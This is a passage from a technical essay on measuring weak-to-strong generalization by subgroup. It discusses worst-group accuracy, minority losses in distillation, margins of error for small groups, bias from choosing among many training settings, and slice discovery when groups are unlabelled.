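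Their explanation is that the selection brings the minority share of the student's data back towards the supervisor's. The wrong labels may matter more than the share. When the supervisor labels a waterbird on land as a landbird, the image teaches the student to rely on the background over the bird. A correctly labelled waterbird on water fits both the true rule and the shortcut of judging by background, so the student can still learn to use the bird. Dropping minority images removes most of the examples that fit only the shortcut.

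The experiment can't separate these two explanations, because a skewed supervisor makes most of its mistakes on minority images. Liu and colleagues could test them by dropping only the minority images that the supervisor mislabelled. If the wrong labels are what matters, the student should do at least as well as after confidence-based selection, even with a much larger minority share.

The remedy also depends on the student being unsure about the mislabelled images. A student that had fully adopted the shortcut would confidently misclassify waterbirds on land, and the selection step would keep those images with their wrong labels.

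#### A comparison in which the score matters more

On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues also report how much larger a relative improvement their remedy gave than the confidence loss of Burns and colleagues did. Subtracting these differences from the improvements in the table above gives approximate figures for the confidence loss, assuming both comparisons cover the same pairs.

| Waterbirds setting | Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
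|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced supervisor, skewed unlabelled data | Retraining | 6.3% | 10.1% |
| | Confidence loss | 1.1% | 6.2% |
| Skewed supervisor, balanced unlabelled data | Retraining | 7.7% | 32.2% |
| | Confidence loss | 1.8% | 28.7% |

Retraining improves both average and worst-group accuracy more than the confidence loss does, but with a skewed supervisor, the size of its lead depends heavily on the measure. The confidence loss achieves less than a quarter of retraining's improvement in average accuracy, so a researcher looking only at that measure might reasonably drop it. It achieves nearly nine tenths of retraining's improvement in worst-group accuracy.

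The large rise in worst-group accuracy and small rise in average accuracy suggest that the confidence loss lowered accuracy in other groups. Suppose the worst group starts at 50% and the average at 80%. The worst group then gains about 14 points, which alone would raise the average by 3.6 points. The average rises by only 1.5 points, so the other three groups must lose nearly 3 points each on average. Both scores are needed to see this trade-off, which someone who cares about rare images may accept and someone whose data are mostly majority images probably won't.

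### Minority losses in ordinary distillation

In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's predictions, usually to get a smaller or faster model that keeps most of the teacher's accuracy. The teacher is typically at least as capable as the student, unlike in weak-to-strong training. Researchers have scored distillation by subgroup for longer than weak-to-strong training, and have found clearer cases where average accuracy rose while minority-group accuracy fell.

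Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher's pet*, treated each class of a dataset as a group. They trained ResNet image classifiers on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, with and without a teacher's predictions. The table shows how much distillation changed the student's accuracy, in percentage points, over all classes and over the ten classes on which it did worst. The first two columns give the depths of the networks.

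| Student | Teacher | Ten worst classes | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | −0.43 | +0.39 |
| 34 | 50 | −2.05 | +0.39 |
| 34 | 34 | −2.60 | +0.42 |
| 18 | 50 | −1.00 | −0.09 |
| 18 | 34 | −3.60 | +0.15 |
| 18 | 18 | −3.80 | −0.13 |

Accuracy on the ten worst classes fell in all six rows, while average accuracy rose in four of them. Ten classes out of 1,000 are 1% of the test images, so a 2.6-point fall in their accuracy lowers the average by less than 0.03 points. When both the teacher and the student had 34 layers, distillation lowered average accuracy on the $k$ worst classes for every $k$ up to 40. As with worst-group accuracy, the worst classes may differ before and after distillation.

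This table shows Lukasik and colleagues' comparison of the student with the same network trained on true labels alone, which is the ceiling in weak-to-strong terms. The weak-to-strong gain is instead measured from the teacher's accuracy. A student that falls short of the ceiling on the worst classes could still be better than its teacher on them.

They also compared the student with its teacher on a long-tailed version of CIFAR-100, in which some of the 100 classes have very few training images. They divided the classes into ten equal sets by the teacher's accuracy. In five of the sets, the teacher on average gave more probability to a wrong class than to the right one. The student was generally even less accurate than the teacher on those classes, although distillation had raised its average accuracy by about 2 points over training on true labels alone. This is a closer precedent for a negative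 group PGR, because the student amplified the teacher's confident mistakes.

On this dataset, distillation lowered accuracy on the ten worst classes from 2.33% to 0.87%. One table in the paper lists this 1.46-point fall under the single worst class, but the detailed results show that it belongs to the worst ten. The single worst class scored 0% with and without distillation. Its accuracy could not fall further, so worst-group accuracy would have shown no change while the classes just above it got worse.

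Distillation does not always lower worst-class accuracy. On ordinary CIFAR-100, it raised average accuracy by 1.93 points and worst-class accuracy by 3.33. The gains were 0.55 and 0.90 points on CIFAR-10, and 1.92 and 4.40 on a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10, so distillation doesn't necessarily hurt rare classes. Lukasik and colleagues suggest that it does harm where the teacher is confidently wrong, and that a model can learn some rare classes well from a few images.

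The same pattern appeared for groups of people when random forests (ensembles of decision trees) were used to predict from census records whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Distillation raised overall accuracy by 3.10 points but lowered it by 5.94 points for Asian men and 2.38 points for Black women.

One remedy makes the student rely less on the teacher and more on the true labels for classes where the teacher does badly. On long-tailed CIFAR-100, this raised accuracy on the ten worst classes from 0.87% to 4.20% and average accuracy from 45.4% to 48.6%. A student in a weak-to-strong experiment has no true labels. The most it could do is give less weight to weak labels in groups where the supervisor is unreliable, which would leave it with less information about the minority.

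*Robust Distillation for Worst-class Performance* (2022) trained students with objectives that favour the worst class. Some of these students beat their teachers on worst-class accuracy, both when the student was the same size as the teacher and when it was smaller. The paper also mapped the trade-off between average error and worst-group error for each distillation method, and its methods improved that trade-off. Reporting results this way is useful because it shows how much average accuracy is lost when the worst group gains.

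It is uncertain how far these losses carry over to weak-to-strong training. A weaker supervisor probably makes more confident mistakes than a strong teacher, which would increase the losses. But a stronger student may recognize what its supervisor missed, which a small student learning from a large teacher usually cannot do. The experiments on Waterbirds, BFFHQ and BG-COCO show no general loss on the worst group, though the supervisor and student there often differ more in what they learned during pretraining than in size.

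### Language models

Most weak-to-strong research uses language models, but no published experiment with them seems to report worst-group accuracy. Jeon and colleagues, for instance, report accuracy and PGR over all test examples in their text classification tasks. The closest evidence comes from tests of fairness and of accuracy on altered text.

In *Generalizing Trust*, Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied whether a student keeps or improves on its supervisor's fairness, robustness and privacy. They used Pythia, a family of small open language models. In the main experiments, the supervisor had 14 million parameters and the student had 410 million. The fairness task was the same kind of census prediction that Lukasik and colleagues used, with sex as the protected attribute.

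Their measure was the demographic parity difference, the difference between the proportion of men and the proportion of women that the model predicts to be high earners. They compared three ways of training:

| Training | Is the student fairer than its supervisor? |
|---|---|
| No fairness penalty | No, about the same |
| Penalty on the supervisor only | No, though both are fairer than without a penalty |
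| Penalty on supervisor and student | Yes |

The fairness penalty discourages predictions that vary with sex. When the researchers applied it to both the supervisor and the student, the student became fairer than the supervisor, and adding the confidence loss made it fairer still. Across the fairness and adversarial experiments, the penalties lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points. The largest improvement in fairness was 3 points, which they equate with a 60% fall in unfairness, so the difference between men and women must have started at about 5 points.

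Plain weak-to-strong training left the disparity roughly unchanged. The improvement required training the student with a penalty that uses the sex of each person in the unlabelled data. A researcher without group labels could not apply this penalty, so the result shows what a student can learn when someone identifies the groups in advance.

Demographic parity also can't replace accuracy by group, because it ignores whether the predictions are right. A model that predicts a low income for everyone has a demographic parity difference of zero, but it is wrong about every high earner. If 30% of men and 10% of women in the data earn more than the threshold, a perfect model would have a difference of 20 points. A student that is fairer by this measure could therefore have higher or lower worst-group accuracy than its supervisor.

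The robustness results of Pawelczyk and colleagues are closer to a subgroup score because they measure accuracy only on texts altered in ways that tend to mislead a model. One test set contains film-review sentences rewritten in other styles, such as Shakespearean English, and the other contains text edited to fool classifiers on six tasks. Without robustness training, the students were more accurate than their supervisor on both. When only the supervisor had robustness training, the students still beat it on the restyled text, 75% to 72%. On the text edited to fool classifiers, that training raised the supervisor's accuracy from 71% to 78%, and the students did not match it.

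Adding robustness training for the student as well restored its advantage on the edited text, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the 14-million-parameter supervisor with a 70-million-parameter one. Each score is an average over a whole test set, and the edited-text scores are also averaged over six tasks, so a student could improve overall while failing on one task or one kind of edit.

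These models are tiny by the standards of 2026, and the results may not hold for larger ones. The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run because the natural language inference data that Sagawa and colleagues used are already divided into six groups. A researcher could train a supervisor, a student and a ceiling model on that task in the usual way, then report accuracy for each group alongside the average.

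## Sampling error in small groups and the choice of settings

In an experiment on the six groups of the natural language inference data, the score for the rarest group would be less reliable than the score for the most common, because a model can do well or badly on a few test examples by luck. If researchers also use group scores to choose training settings, luck affects which student they report.

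### Margins of error by group size

Suppose a model's true accuracy on a group is $a$, and the test set contains $n$ examples of that group. The measured accuracy varies from one test set to another, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}} .$$

About 95% of test sets give a result within 1.96 standard errors of $a$, a distance called the 95% margin of error. The table shows this margin for a true accuracy of 80%, using group sizes from the datasets of Liu and colleagues.

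| Number of examples | Where the number comes from | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,804 | All four Waterbirds test groups together | ±1.8 |
| 451 | One Waterbirds test group | ±3.7 |
| 250 | One BG-COCO test group | ±5.0 |
| 198 | One BFFHQ test group | ±5.6 |
| 56 | Waterbirds on land in the training set | ±10.5 |

The last row is for a hypothetical test set with the same size and mix as the Waterbirds training set. Halving a margin of error takes four times as many examples. Measuring accuracy on waterbirds on land to within 5 points would take about 246 such images, which means a test set of roughly 21,000 images with this mix. This is a good reason to build a test set with groups of equal size. To get enough minority examples, Liu and colleagues made extra images for Waterbirds and combined several subsets of BFFHQ.

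The formula fails when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. It gives a margin of error of zero for a model that gets all 198 images right, although the model could still miss the next one. Wilson's interval, a standard correction, gives a range of 98.1% to 100%. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) uses Wilson intervals to evaluate a model that detects enlarged hearts on chest X-rays.

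Their results also show that a large subgroup can still give an imprecise estimate. For 1,696 images of patients with a collapsed lung, accuracy was 95% with a margin of 1 point, but sensitivity, the share of enlarged hearts that the model detected, was 39% with a margin of 25 points. Only patients who have an enlarged heart count towards sensitivity, and there must have been few of them in that subgroup. The groups in Waterbirds combine a label with an attribute, so their accuracies resemble sensitivity within a subgroup, and their precision depends on the number of examples with both.

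### Why the lowest measured accuracy is biased

Each group's measured accuracy is about equally likely to be too high or too low, but the lowest of several tends to be too low, because taking the minimum favours groups whose measured accuracy fell below their true accuracy by chance. If four groups all have a true accuracy of 80% and 198 test examples each, the expected measured worst-group accuracy is about 77%. It is about 78% with 451 examples per group and about 74.5% with 56.

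The downward bias in measured worst-group accuracy grows with the number of groups. If 81 groups of ten images each, as on ImageNet-9, all had a true accuracy of 80%, the expected worst-group accuracy would be only about 46%.

The bias is largest when the groups have similar true accuracies, because any of them can score lowest. It almost disappears when one group is far below the others, because that group will score lowest on nearly every test set. The bias can therefore differ between a supervisor and its student, even on the same test images. The next table assumes 198 images per group.

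| True accuracies of the four groups | True worst group | Expected measured worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor: 80, 80, 80, 80 | 80 | 77.1 |
| Student: 78, 95, 95, 95 | 78 | 78.0 |

The student's true worst-group accuracy is 2 points lower than its supervisor's, but its expected measured worst-group accuracy is 0.9 points higher. Sampling error can also understate a student's gain. If the supervisor has 60% accuracy on one group and 95% on the other three, and the student has 80% on all four, the true worst-group gain is 20 points but the expected measured gain is about 17.

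Averaging worst-group accuracies over many pairs of models does not remove the bias, because each minimum contains it. One remedy is to use half of the test images to find the worst group and the other half to measure that group's accuracy. The measured accuracy is then unbiased for that group, but the group may not be the true worst one, and the margin of error is about 1.4 times as wide. Publishing each group's accuracy and number of examples is simpler and lets readers judge whether the lowest accuracy stands out.

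### Making group comparisons more reliable

**Resampling within groups.** Some scores, such as PGR, have no simple formula for their margin of error. A researcher can instead draw 198 images at random from a group of 198, allowing repeats, and resample every other group the same way. After recomputing the score on many such samples, the researcher takes the middle 95% of the results as an interval. Bissoto and colleagues drew 1,000 samples within each subgroup to get intervals for the AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one.

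Drawing images within each group keeps a rare group from shrinking or vanishing in some samples. To get an interval for PGR, the researcher must use the same drawn images for the supervisor, the student and the ceiling. The method is less suitable for worst-group accuracy, because each sample repeats the downward bias that comes from taking a minimum. If four groups all measure 80%, the resampled minima will centre on 77%.

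**Comparing models on the same examples.** Suppose that a supervisor gets 158 of 198 images right and its student gets 166, a gain of 4 points. If the two accuracies came from separate test sets, the margin on the gain would be about 7.6 points. They usually come from the same images, and the images that both models get right or both get wrong do not affect the gain. Let $b$ be the number that only the student gets right and $c$ the number that only the supervisor gets right. The gain is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is

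$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} .$$

| Only the student is right | Only the supervisor is right | Gain | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 4.0 | ±3.4 |
| 14 | 6 | 4.0 | ±4.4 |
| 24 | 16 | 4.0 | ±6.2 |

The gain is clearly above zero only in the first row. In weak-to-strong experiments, students learn from their supervisors' labels and often agree with them, so a paired comparison should help a lot. It requires each model's prediction on each image, not just published accuracies. Bissoto and colleagues used a test for separate samples, which was appropriate because they compared one model's accuracy on two different sets of patients.

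These margins cover only the chance variation from sampling the test set. A supervisor trained on other labelled images might make quite different mistakes, and even a new random seed can matter a lot. The wildlife-photograph supervisors of Jeon and colleagues had a standard deviation of 6.6 points across seeds.

Training ten students on one supervisor's labels does not measure the variation between supervisors, because all ten learn from the same labeling errors. Suppose a group's accuracy has a standard deviation of 6 points between supervisors and 2 points between students of the same supervisor. The mean of ten students under one supervisor then has a standard deviation of about 6.0 points. Training two students under each of five supervisors reduces this to about 2.8 points for the same number of students.

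Liu and colleagues averaged their retraining results over several seeds, but their tables give no margins of error. In *Correcting Performance Estimation Bias in Imbalanced Classification with Minority Subconcepts*, Maxson, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) ran neural network experiments on medical images, splitting the data ten times into training, validation, calibration and test sets and keeping all of a patient's images in the same set. Repeated splits change both the training and the test examples, so the spread of the results covers more sources of random variation than changing only the seed.

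**Setting a minimum group size.** Maxson and colleagues, who study classes made up of subtypes of unequal size, included a benchmark dataset only if its smallest subtype had more than eight examples, to avoid unstable results. That minimum is low, since an accuracy of 80% on nine examples has a margin of error of about 26 points. *FOCUS* (Restrepo, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that interpret photographs of the retina, compares age and sex groups on only three of its ten datasets, where the labels, patient information and subgroup sizes allowed it.

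A strict minimum group size can hide serious failures that even a small group is large enough to reveal. In an example from Maxson and colleagues, a model recognizes 95% of a common subtype and 10% of a rare one that makes up a tenth of the class, so it still recognizes 86.5% of the class overall. If the test set had only 20 examples of the rare subtype and the model got two right, the Wilson interval would run from about 3% to 30%. Twenty examples are too few to distinguish 78% accuracy from 82%, but they are enough to show that the model does poorly on this subtype. It seems better to report small groups with their counts and intervals than to leave them out.

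**Correcting for many comparisons.** Liu and colleagues' ten model pairs, three datasets and four groups per dataset make 120 comparisons between a student and its supervisor. If no group's true accuracy differed between the two models, a test with a 5% error rate would still flag about six comparisons, three as gains and three as losses. Bissoto and colleagues applied the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests to keep the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. After the correction, seven of the 15 subgroups that their algorithm found still differed significantly in sensitivity from the remaining patients.

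Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real losses harder to detect. For a measured accuracy of 80% on 198 examples, the correction widens the margin of error from 5.6 points to 7.1 with four comparisons and to about 10 with 120. A student could lose 8 points on a minority group without the loss being significant. Missing that loss may be worse than a false alarm for someone worried about hidden failures, so "no significant decline" should not count as evidence that a group is safe.

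### PGR on small test sets

PGR is especially vulnerable to sampling error because it divides by a gap that is itself a noisy measurement. If the supervisor gets 188 of a majority group's 198 images right (95%) and the ceiling gets 194 (98%), the gap is six images. A student that gets 191 right has a group PGR of 50%, and one more correct answer would raise it to 67%. The student's accuracy has a margin of error of about 2.6 points in either direction, which corresponds to about 85 points of PGR, even if the supervisor and ceiling scores were exact.

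If the ceiling is right on eight images that the supervisor misses and wrong on two that the supervisor gets right, the gap between them has a margin of error of 3.1 points, so it could be zero. In about 3% of resamples the gap would be zero or negative, and the PGR would be undefined or have the wrong sign. For this group, it is sensible to report only that all three models score between 95% and 98%.

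Researchers have raised this doubt about whole test sets too. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained large language models on smaller models' answers to mathematics problems. They kept only the questions on which the smaller model's repeated answers were consistent enough. They then had the larger model answer the discarded questions and added its most consistent answers to the training data.

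Their main test set had 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, and they asked whether that was enough to measure PGR precisely. With DeepSeek models, the weak model solved 11.4% of the problems and the ceiling 19.6%, a gap of 41 problems, so each problem changed PGR by 2.4 points. They then tested the models on 5,000 problems. The threshold in the table is how often the weak model's most common answer had to appear among its ten attempts.

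| Model | 500 problems | 5,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| Ceiling | 19.6% | 20.1% |
| Student, 30% threshold | 21.2% (PGR 120%) | 20.0% (PGR 99%) |
| Student, 40% threshold | 19.6% (PGR 100%) | 17.6% (PGR 76%) |
| Student, 50% threshold | 17.6% (PGR 76%) | 16.8% (PGR 70%) |
| Best second-stage student on the 500 | 21.8% (PGR 127%) | 20.9% (PGR 107%) |

Performance gap recovered (PGR) was lower on the set of 5,000 problems than on the set of 500 for 12 of the 13 students. Eight of the 13 matched or beat the ceiling on the 500 problems, but only three did on the 5,000.

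Shi and colleagues attribute the lower PGRs to the weak model's lower score on the larger set, and conclude that the 500 problems are reliable enough. That doesn't explain the drop for the student with a 40% threshold. This student matched the ceiling on the 500 problems, so a change in the weak model's score alone would have left its PGR at 100%. Its PGR dropped because its own accuracy fell by 2 points while the ceiling's rose by half a point. A 2-point change is well within the 3.5-point margin of error for 500 problems. The results on the larger set support the claim that the method works, but they don't justify reporting PGR to two decimal places.

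### The best of many settings

Taking a minimum biases a result downward, but reporting the best of many settings biases it upward, because the chosen setting tends to be lucky as well as good. The 127% PGR reported by Shi and colleagues was the highest of 13 second-stage settings on the 500 problems, and they mention no separate validation set. On the 5,000 problems, that setting's PGR fell to 107% and a different setting had the highest PGR.

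To avoid inflated scores, researchers usually choose settings on validation data and then report the chosen model's score on test data that played no part in the choice. They must still decide which validation score to use. If validation scores ranked the Waterbirds models of Sagawa and colleagues as the test scores did, a researcher using the natural-mix average would choose ordinary training. A researcher using worst-group accuracy would choose group DRO, which was almost 28 points better on the worst group and 3.5 points worse on average. The two rules can also agree. Among the versions of ordinary training that Sagawa and colleagues tried, training to convergence was best by both scores.

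Worst-group accuracy is also a noisy basis for choosing settings when the validation groups are small. If someone set aside a fifth of the Waterbirds training images for validation, about 11 would be waterbirds on land, and each would account for about 9 points of that group's accuracy. Those images would be enough to reject a setting that fails the group completely, but not to rank settings that differ by 5 points. Group-balanced accuracy varies less because it uses every group, though it can hide a decline in one of them.

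#### How the retraining method got its settings

The retraining method of Liu and colleagues needs no group labels during training, but it has two settings, the fraction $p$ of images to keep and the loss parameter $q$. They tried every combination of five values of $p$ and three of $q$ except the one that repeats plain training, for a total of 14 candidates. With a skewed supervisor and balanced unlabelled data, they allowed only the three smallest values of $p$, leaving nine candidates.

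Restricting $p$ in this way uses some group information, because the researcher has to know that the supervisor's data are skewed and the student's are not, though not which group each image belongs to. Liu and colleagues assume that the supervisor's minority share is usually known in practice, which is plausible for a benchmark but less so for a company's old customer records.

The paper splits off a fifth of the test set for validation "when required". The test set has equal groups, so the validation set presumably does too, with about 90 images per group on Waterbirds and 40 on BFFHQ. The paper does not specify which metric, such as average or worst-group accuracy, was used to pick the settings. Even plain accuracy gives the minority half of the weight on a set with equal groups, and building such a set requires group labels. A user without group labels could run the retraining but could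 not tune it this way, and might get smaller improvements than the published ones.

The comparison with the confidence loss has a related problem. Liu and colleagues tried four strengths of that loss, against 14 or nine combinations for their own method. If the scores used to choose the settings are also the ones reported, the method with more candidates has more chances to score well because of validation noise, which does not guarantee a better model on new test data. The published gap between the methods on worst-group accuracy is under 4 percentage points of relative improvement, so the comparison is worth repeating with equal numbers of candidates and a separate test set.

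Bissoto and colleagues handled tuning more strictly in a small experiment on pacemakers, which seemed to confuse their X-ray model. They used group DRO to protect a subgroup that their algorithm had found, and tuned it using only that subgroup's labels. They reserved 200 images with true pacemaker labels for the final test, where balanced accuracy on the pacemaker cases rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. The test was not fully separate from the earlier steps, because those pacemaker labels had also helped them identify the subgroup. With at most 200 images, a 3.2-point rise is too small to be convincing without a paired comparison.

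#### Stopping by true labels or by weak labels

Training length is also a setting. OpenAI's "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" reports that large students with much smaller supervisors often improved at first and then got worse, sometimes within a single pass through the data. On language tasks, stopping at the best moment according to the true labels added about 15 points of PGR compared with the end of training, and about 10 compared with stopping by agreement with held-out weak labels. On reward modelling it added about 5 points.

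The OpenAI team called stopping by true labels "cheating", since a real weak-to-strong problem has none. Two papers can thus report PGRs 10 points apart for the same models and data just because one stopped by true labels and the other by weak ones. The team also noted that its best accuracies might be slightly overstated, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. It did limit its tuning in other ways, adjusting its methods only on models smaller than the full GPT-4 and on eight of the 22 language datasets.

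Weak labels can legitimately be used to choose settings, but they are a poor guide to accuracy on minority groups. Suppose a supervisor labels birds only by their background. On the Waterbirds training mix, a student that does the same agrees with every weak label, while a student that recognizes every bird correctly agrees with only 95% of them. Choosing by agreement with weak labels would select the first student, which is wrong on every minority image.

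The best time to stop training may also differ between groups. When Sagawa and colleagues trained on true labels, stopping after one pass gave very low accuracy on the minority group. With weak labels, longer training also gives the student more time to learn the supervisor's mistakes, which may be concentrated in the same group. A researcher could see which effect is larger by measuring each group's accuracy against true labels throughout weak-to-strong training, without using those labels to choose the stopping point.

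## Scoring a student when the groups have not been labelled

Worst-group accuracy is easy to compute on Waterbirds because the researchers pasted in the backgrounds and know which one each bird has. Nobody has equivalent group labels for the 22 language datasets of Burns and colleagues, who described their supervisors' bias as unknown. Detailed records don't always solve the problem. Bissoto and colleagues used an unusually well-annotated collection of chest X-rays, and their algorithm still found two groups with similar recorded profiles but a 6-point difference in accuracy.

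A researcher without group labels can still learn something from true labels, the similarity between examples, or a test set built for the purpose.

### The supervisor's right and wrong answers

True labels are enough to split the test set into the examples the supervisor got right and those it got wrong. Let $W$ be the supervisor's accuracy, $r$ the share of its right answers that the student keeps, and $c$ the share of its wrong answers that the student corrects. The student's accuracy is then

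$$S = W r + (1-W)\,c .$$

Suppose the supervisor scores 80%, and the student keeps 97% of the supervisor's right answers and corrects 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 examples, the student keeps 776 right answers and corrects 60 wrong ones, for an accuracy of 83.6%. It also gets 24 answers wrong that the supervisor had right, so it would have to correct 12% of the supervisor's wrong answers to match the supervisor.

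A student that keeps 90% of its supervisor's right answers and corrects 58% of the wrong ones also scores 83.6%. It relies much less on its supervisor than the other student does, but both have the same average accuracy and PGR.

On a yes-or-no task, a student that does not correct a wrong answer must repeat it. The student and supervisor therefore agree on a share $A = Wr + (1-W)(1-c)$ of the examples, which is 91.6% for the first student. Subtracting gives

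$$S - A = (1-W)(2c-1),$$

so agreement is lower than the student's accuracy only if the student corrects more than half of its supervisor's mistakes. With more than two possible answers, the formula for $S$ still holds, but the one for $A$ does not, because the student can replace one wrong answer with another.

Burns and colleagues measured how often the student agreed with its supervisor on the whole test set, on the examples the supervisor got right, and on those it got wrong. With plain fine-tuning, agreement was consistently high and often well above the supervisor's accuracy, which can happen only if the student repeats some of the supervisor's mistakes. The confidence loss lowered agreement, mainly because students copied fewer mistakes. In a few of the most successful settings, agreement fell below the student's accuracy, so on yes-or-no tasks those students must have corrected more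 than half of the supervisor's mistakes.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also split the examples by whether the strong ceiling was right. They used four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters, three students of 7 to 9 billion, and 15 of the language tasks from Burns and colleagues. The student was right 71.9% of the time when the supervisor was wrong and the ceiling was right, and 42.2% of the time when the supervisor was right and the ceiling was wrong.

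Goel and colleagues credit the 71.9% to knowledge the large model already had and the 42.2% to knowledge it gained from the supervisor. The explanation for the 42.2% is less certain, because another large model trained on different true labels would probably also get some of those examples right. Training such a model would show how much of the 42.2% comes from chance variation between strong models.

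Their averages also suggest that the ceiling is not a true upper limit. The supervisor scored 79.2%, the student 82.5% and the ceiling 86.3%, but a student that combined the knowledge of the supervisor and the ceiling could reach an estimated 89.2%, a PGR of about 141%.

Scoring the student separately on the examples the supervisor got right and wrong can still miss a minority group that gets worse, because the two scores don't show whether the remaining mistakes have something in common. In Example A, the supervisor is wrong on 95 majority and 60 minority examples out of 2,000. Suppose the student corrects 57 of the majority mistakes and none of the minority ones, and gets wrong 10 minority examples that the supervisor got right. It then keeps 99.5% of the supervisor's right answers and corrects 37% of the wrong ones, which looks better than the student in the first example. But its minority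 accuracy is 30%, compared with the supervisor's 40%.

A researcher with no true labels could look at the examples where the student and supervisor disagree. If only one of the two models follows the cue, many of these may be minority examples.

### The worst subset of a given size

Another way to score a student without group labels is to measure its accuracy on whichever tenth of the test set it does worst on. But if each answer is marked right or wrong, the result depends only on average accuracy.

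Suppose a model has an error rate $e$ on $n$ examples, and we want the worst subset containing a share $\alpha$ of them. The worst subset includes as many of the $en$ mistakes as will fit into its $\alpha n$ places. If there are at least $\alpha n$ mistakes, they fill the subset and its accuracy is zero. Otherwise the subset contains all $en$ mistakes, and its error rate is $en/\alpha n = e/\alpha$. The worst-subset accuracy is therefore

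$$\max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{e}{\alpha}\right).$$

The student in Example A has an error rate of 5.4%, so its accuracy is 46% on the worst tenth of its examples and 0% on the worst twentieth. The earlier comparison student also had 94.6% average accuracy, so it gets the same two scores, although it makes far fewer mistakes on the minority.

PGR doesn't change either. On their worst tenths, the supervisor in Example A scores 22.5%, the student 46% and the ceiling 71%, which gives the same PGR of 48%. Each model's error rate is multiplied by $1/\alpha$, and this factor cancels as long as no model's error rate exceeds $\alpha$.

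*Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021) proves the formula. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) proves a related result about the worst case over all test distributions within a given distance of the training distribution. With right-or-wrong scoring, the model with the lower ordinary error also has the lower worst-case error, unless the worst-case error has already reached 100%.

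#### Limiting which subsets count

The worst subset is uninformative because it can pick out individual mistakes. Hu and colleagues prevent this by requiring the test mix to change by whole groups, so that a group's right answers come along with its wrong ones. For one measure of distance and moderate shifts, their worst-case error is

$$R + \sqrt{\delta}\,\sqrt{\sum_g p_g (R_g - R)^2},$$

where $R$ is the overall error, $R_g$ the error on group $g$, $p_g$ its share, and $\delta$ the size of the allowed shift. The second term grows with the differences between groups. With $\delta = 0.5$, the value in their experiments, the worst mix in Example A has about 20% minority examples instead of 5%. The worst-case error is then 15.9% for the student in Example A and 11.1% for the comparison student.

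Their experiments show the effect of this restriction in training. The next table gives error rates on Adult, a set of census records, where the groups are the two classes.

| Training method | Ordinary error | Worst-case error when the class mix shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.3% | 30.4% |
| Robust to any nearby distribution | 15.4% | 30.4% |
| Robust to changes in the class mix | 18.7% | 19.1% |

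Robust training without group labels did no better than ordinary training. With group labels, it cut the worst-case error by more than a third but raised average error by 3.4 points.

*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) limits the subsets in another way. The researcher chooses attributes, which can be continuous, such as age, and measures the model's worst performance over all subpopulations of a given size that those attributes define. The method first estimates how performance depends on the attributes, then uses that estimate to find the worst subpopulation.

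If the only attribute in Example A were majority or minority, the worst tenth would contain the whole minority and an equal number of majority examples. The student would score 64% on it and the comparison student 78%. This method combines attributes automatically, but someone still has to choose and record them.

#### Grading the mistakes

A loss with many possible values can also distinguish students that have the same accuracy on their worst subset. Suppose two students get the same 108 of 2,000 examples wrong. One gives the true answer a probability of 40% on each of those examples, and the other gives it 1%. Both have 0% accuracy on their worst twentieth of examples, but their cross-entropy losses there are about 0.9 and 4.6.

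This difference reflects how confident the mistakes are, not whether they belong to the same group. Mislabelled test images can also distort it, because a model that is confidently right about one gets a very large loss.

Scores on individual examples can also be graded, rather than all-or-nothing, if the model is randomized. A classifier that tosses a coin has an expected accuracy of 50% on every subset, while a fixed classifier with 50% average accuracy scores 0% on the half of the examples where it does worst. *Boosted CVaR Classification* proves more generally that a randomized model's worst-subset error is never higher than that of a fixed model with the same average error.

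### Finding groups automatically

Without recorded attributes, researchers can use similarity between examples to limit which subsets count. They call this slice discovery, where a slice is a group of similar examples on which a model does badly. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, describe a method that amounts to the worst-subset calculation with a bonus for similarity:

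1. **Represent the examples.** A pretrained network turns each example into a list of numbers, so that similar examples have similar lists.
2. **Link neighbours.** The method links each example to its $k$ nearest neighbours. Let $q_{ij}$ be 1 if example $j$ is among the nearest neighbours of $i$, and 0 otherwise.
3. **Measure the loss.** Let $\ell_i$ be the loss of the model under test on example $i$, which requires a true label.
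4. **Choose the group.** Each example gets a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1. An optimizer finds the weights that maximize

$$\sum_i w_i \ell_i + \lambda \sum_{i,j} w_i w_j q_{ij}, \qquad \text{with } \sum_i w_i \le \alpha n .$$

5. **Keep the top share.** The examples with the highest weights form the group. To find another group, the researcher removes these examples and repeats the search.

With $\lambda = 0$, this is the worst-subset problem again. Suppose the group has room for three examples and each mistake has a loss of 1. Three scattered mistakes get no bonus and total 3. Two mistakes and one right answer that are all neighbours of each other total $2 + 6\lambda$, so the method selects them instead when $\lambda$ exceeds 1/6. The chosen group can therefore include right answers, which makes its accuracy informative.

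#### How well the methods find known groups

Researchers test these methods by hiding the labels of known groups and checking whether the methods recover the groups. A common score is precision at ten, the share of a found group's ten most typical members that belong to the known group. Yu and colleagues tested their method on a benchmark that includes models misled by a spurious correlation. In those cases, their method's precision at ten was 47.4%, compared with 36.2% for Domino, a widely used older method.

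*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on Waterbirds. For each of the two minority groups, it used the found group that matched best. The last column shows the share of that whole found group that belonged to the minority group.

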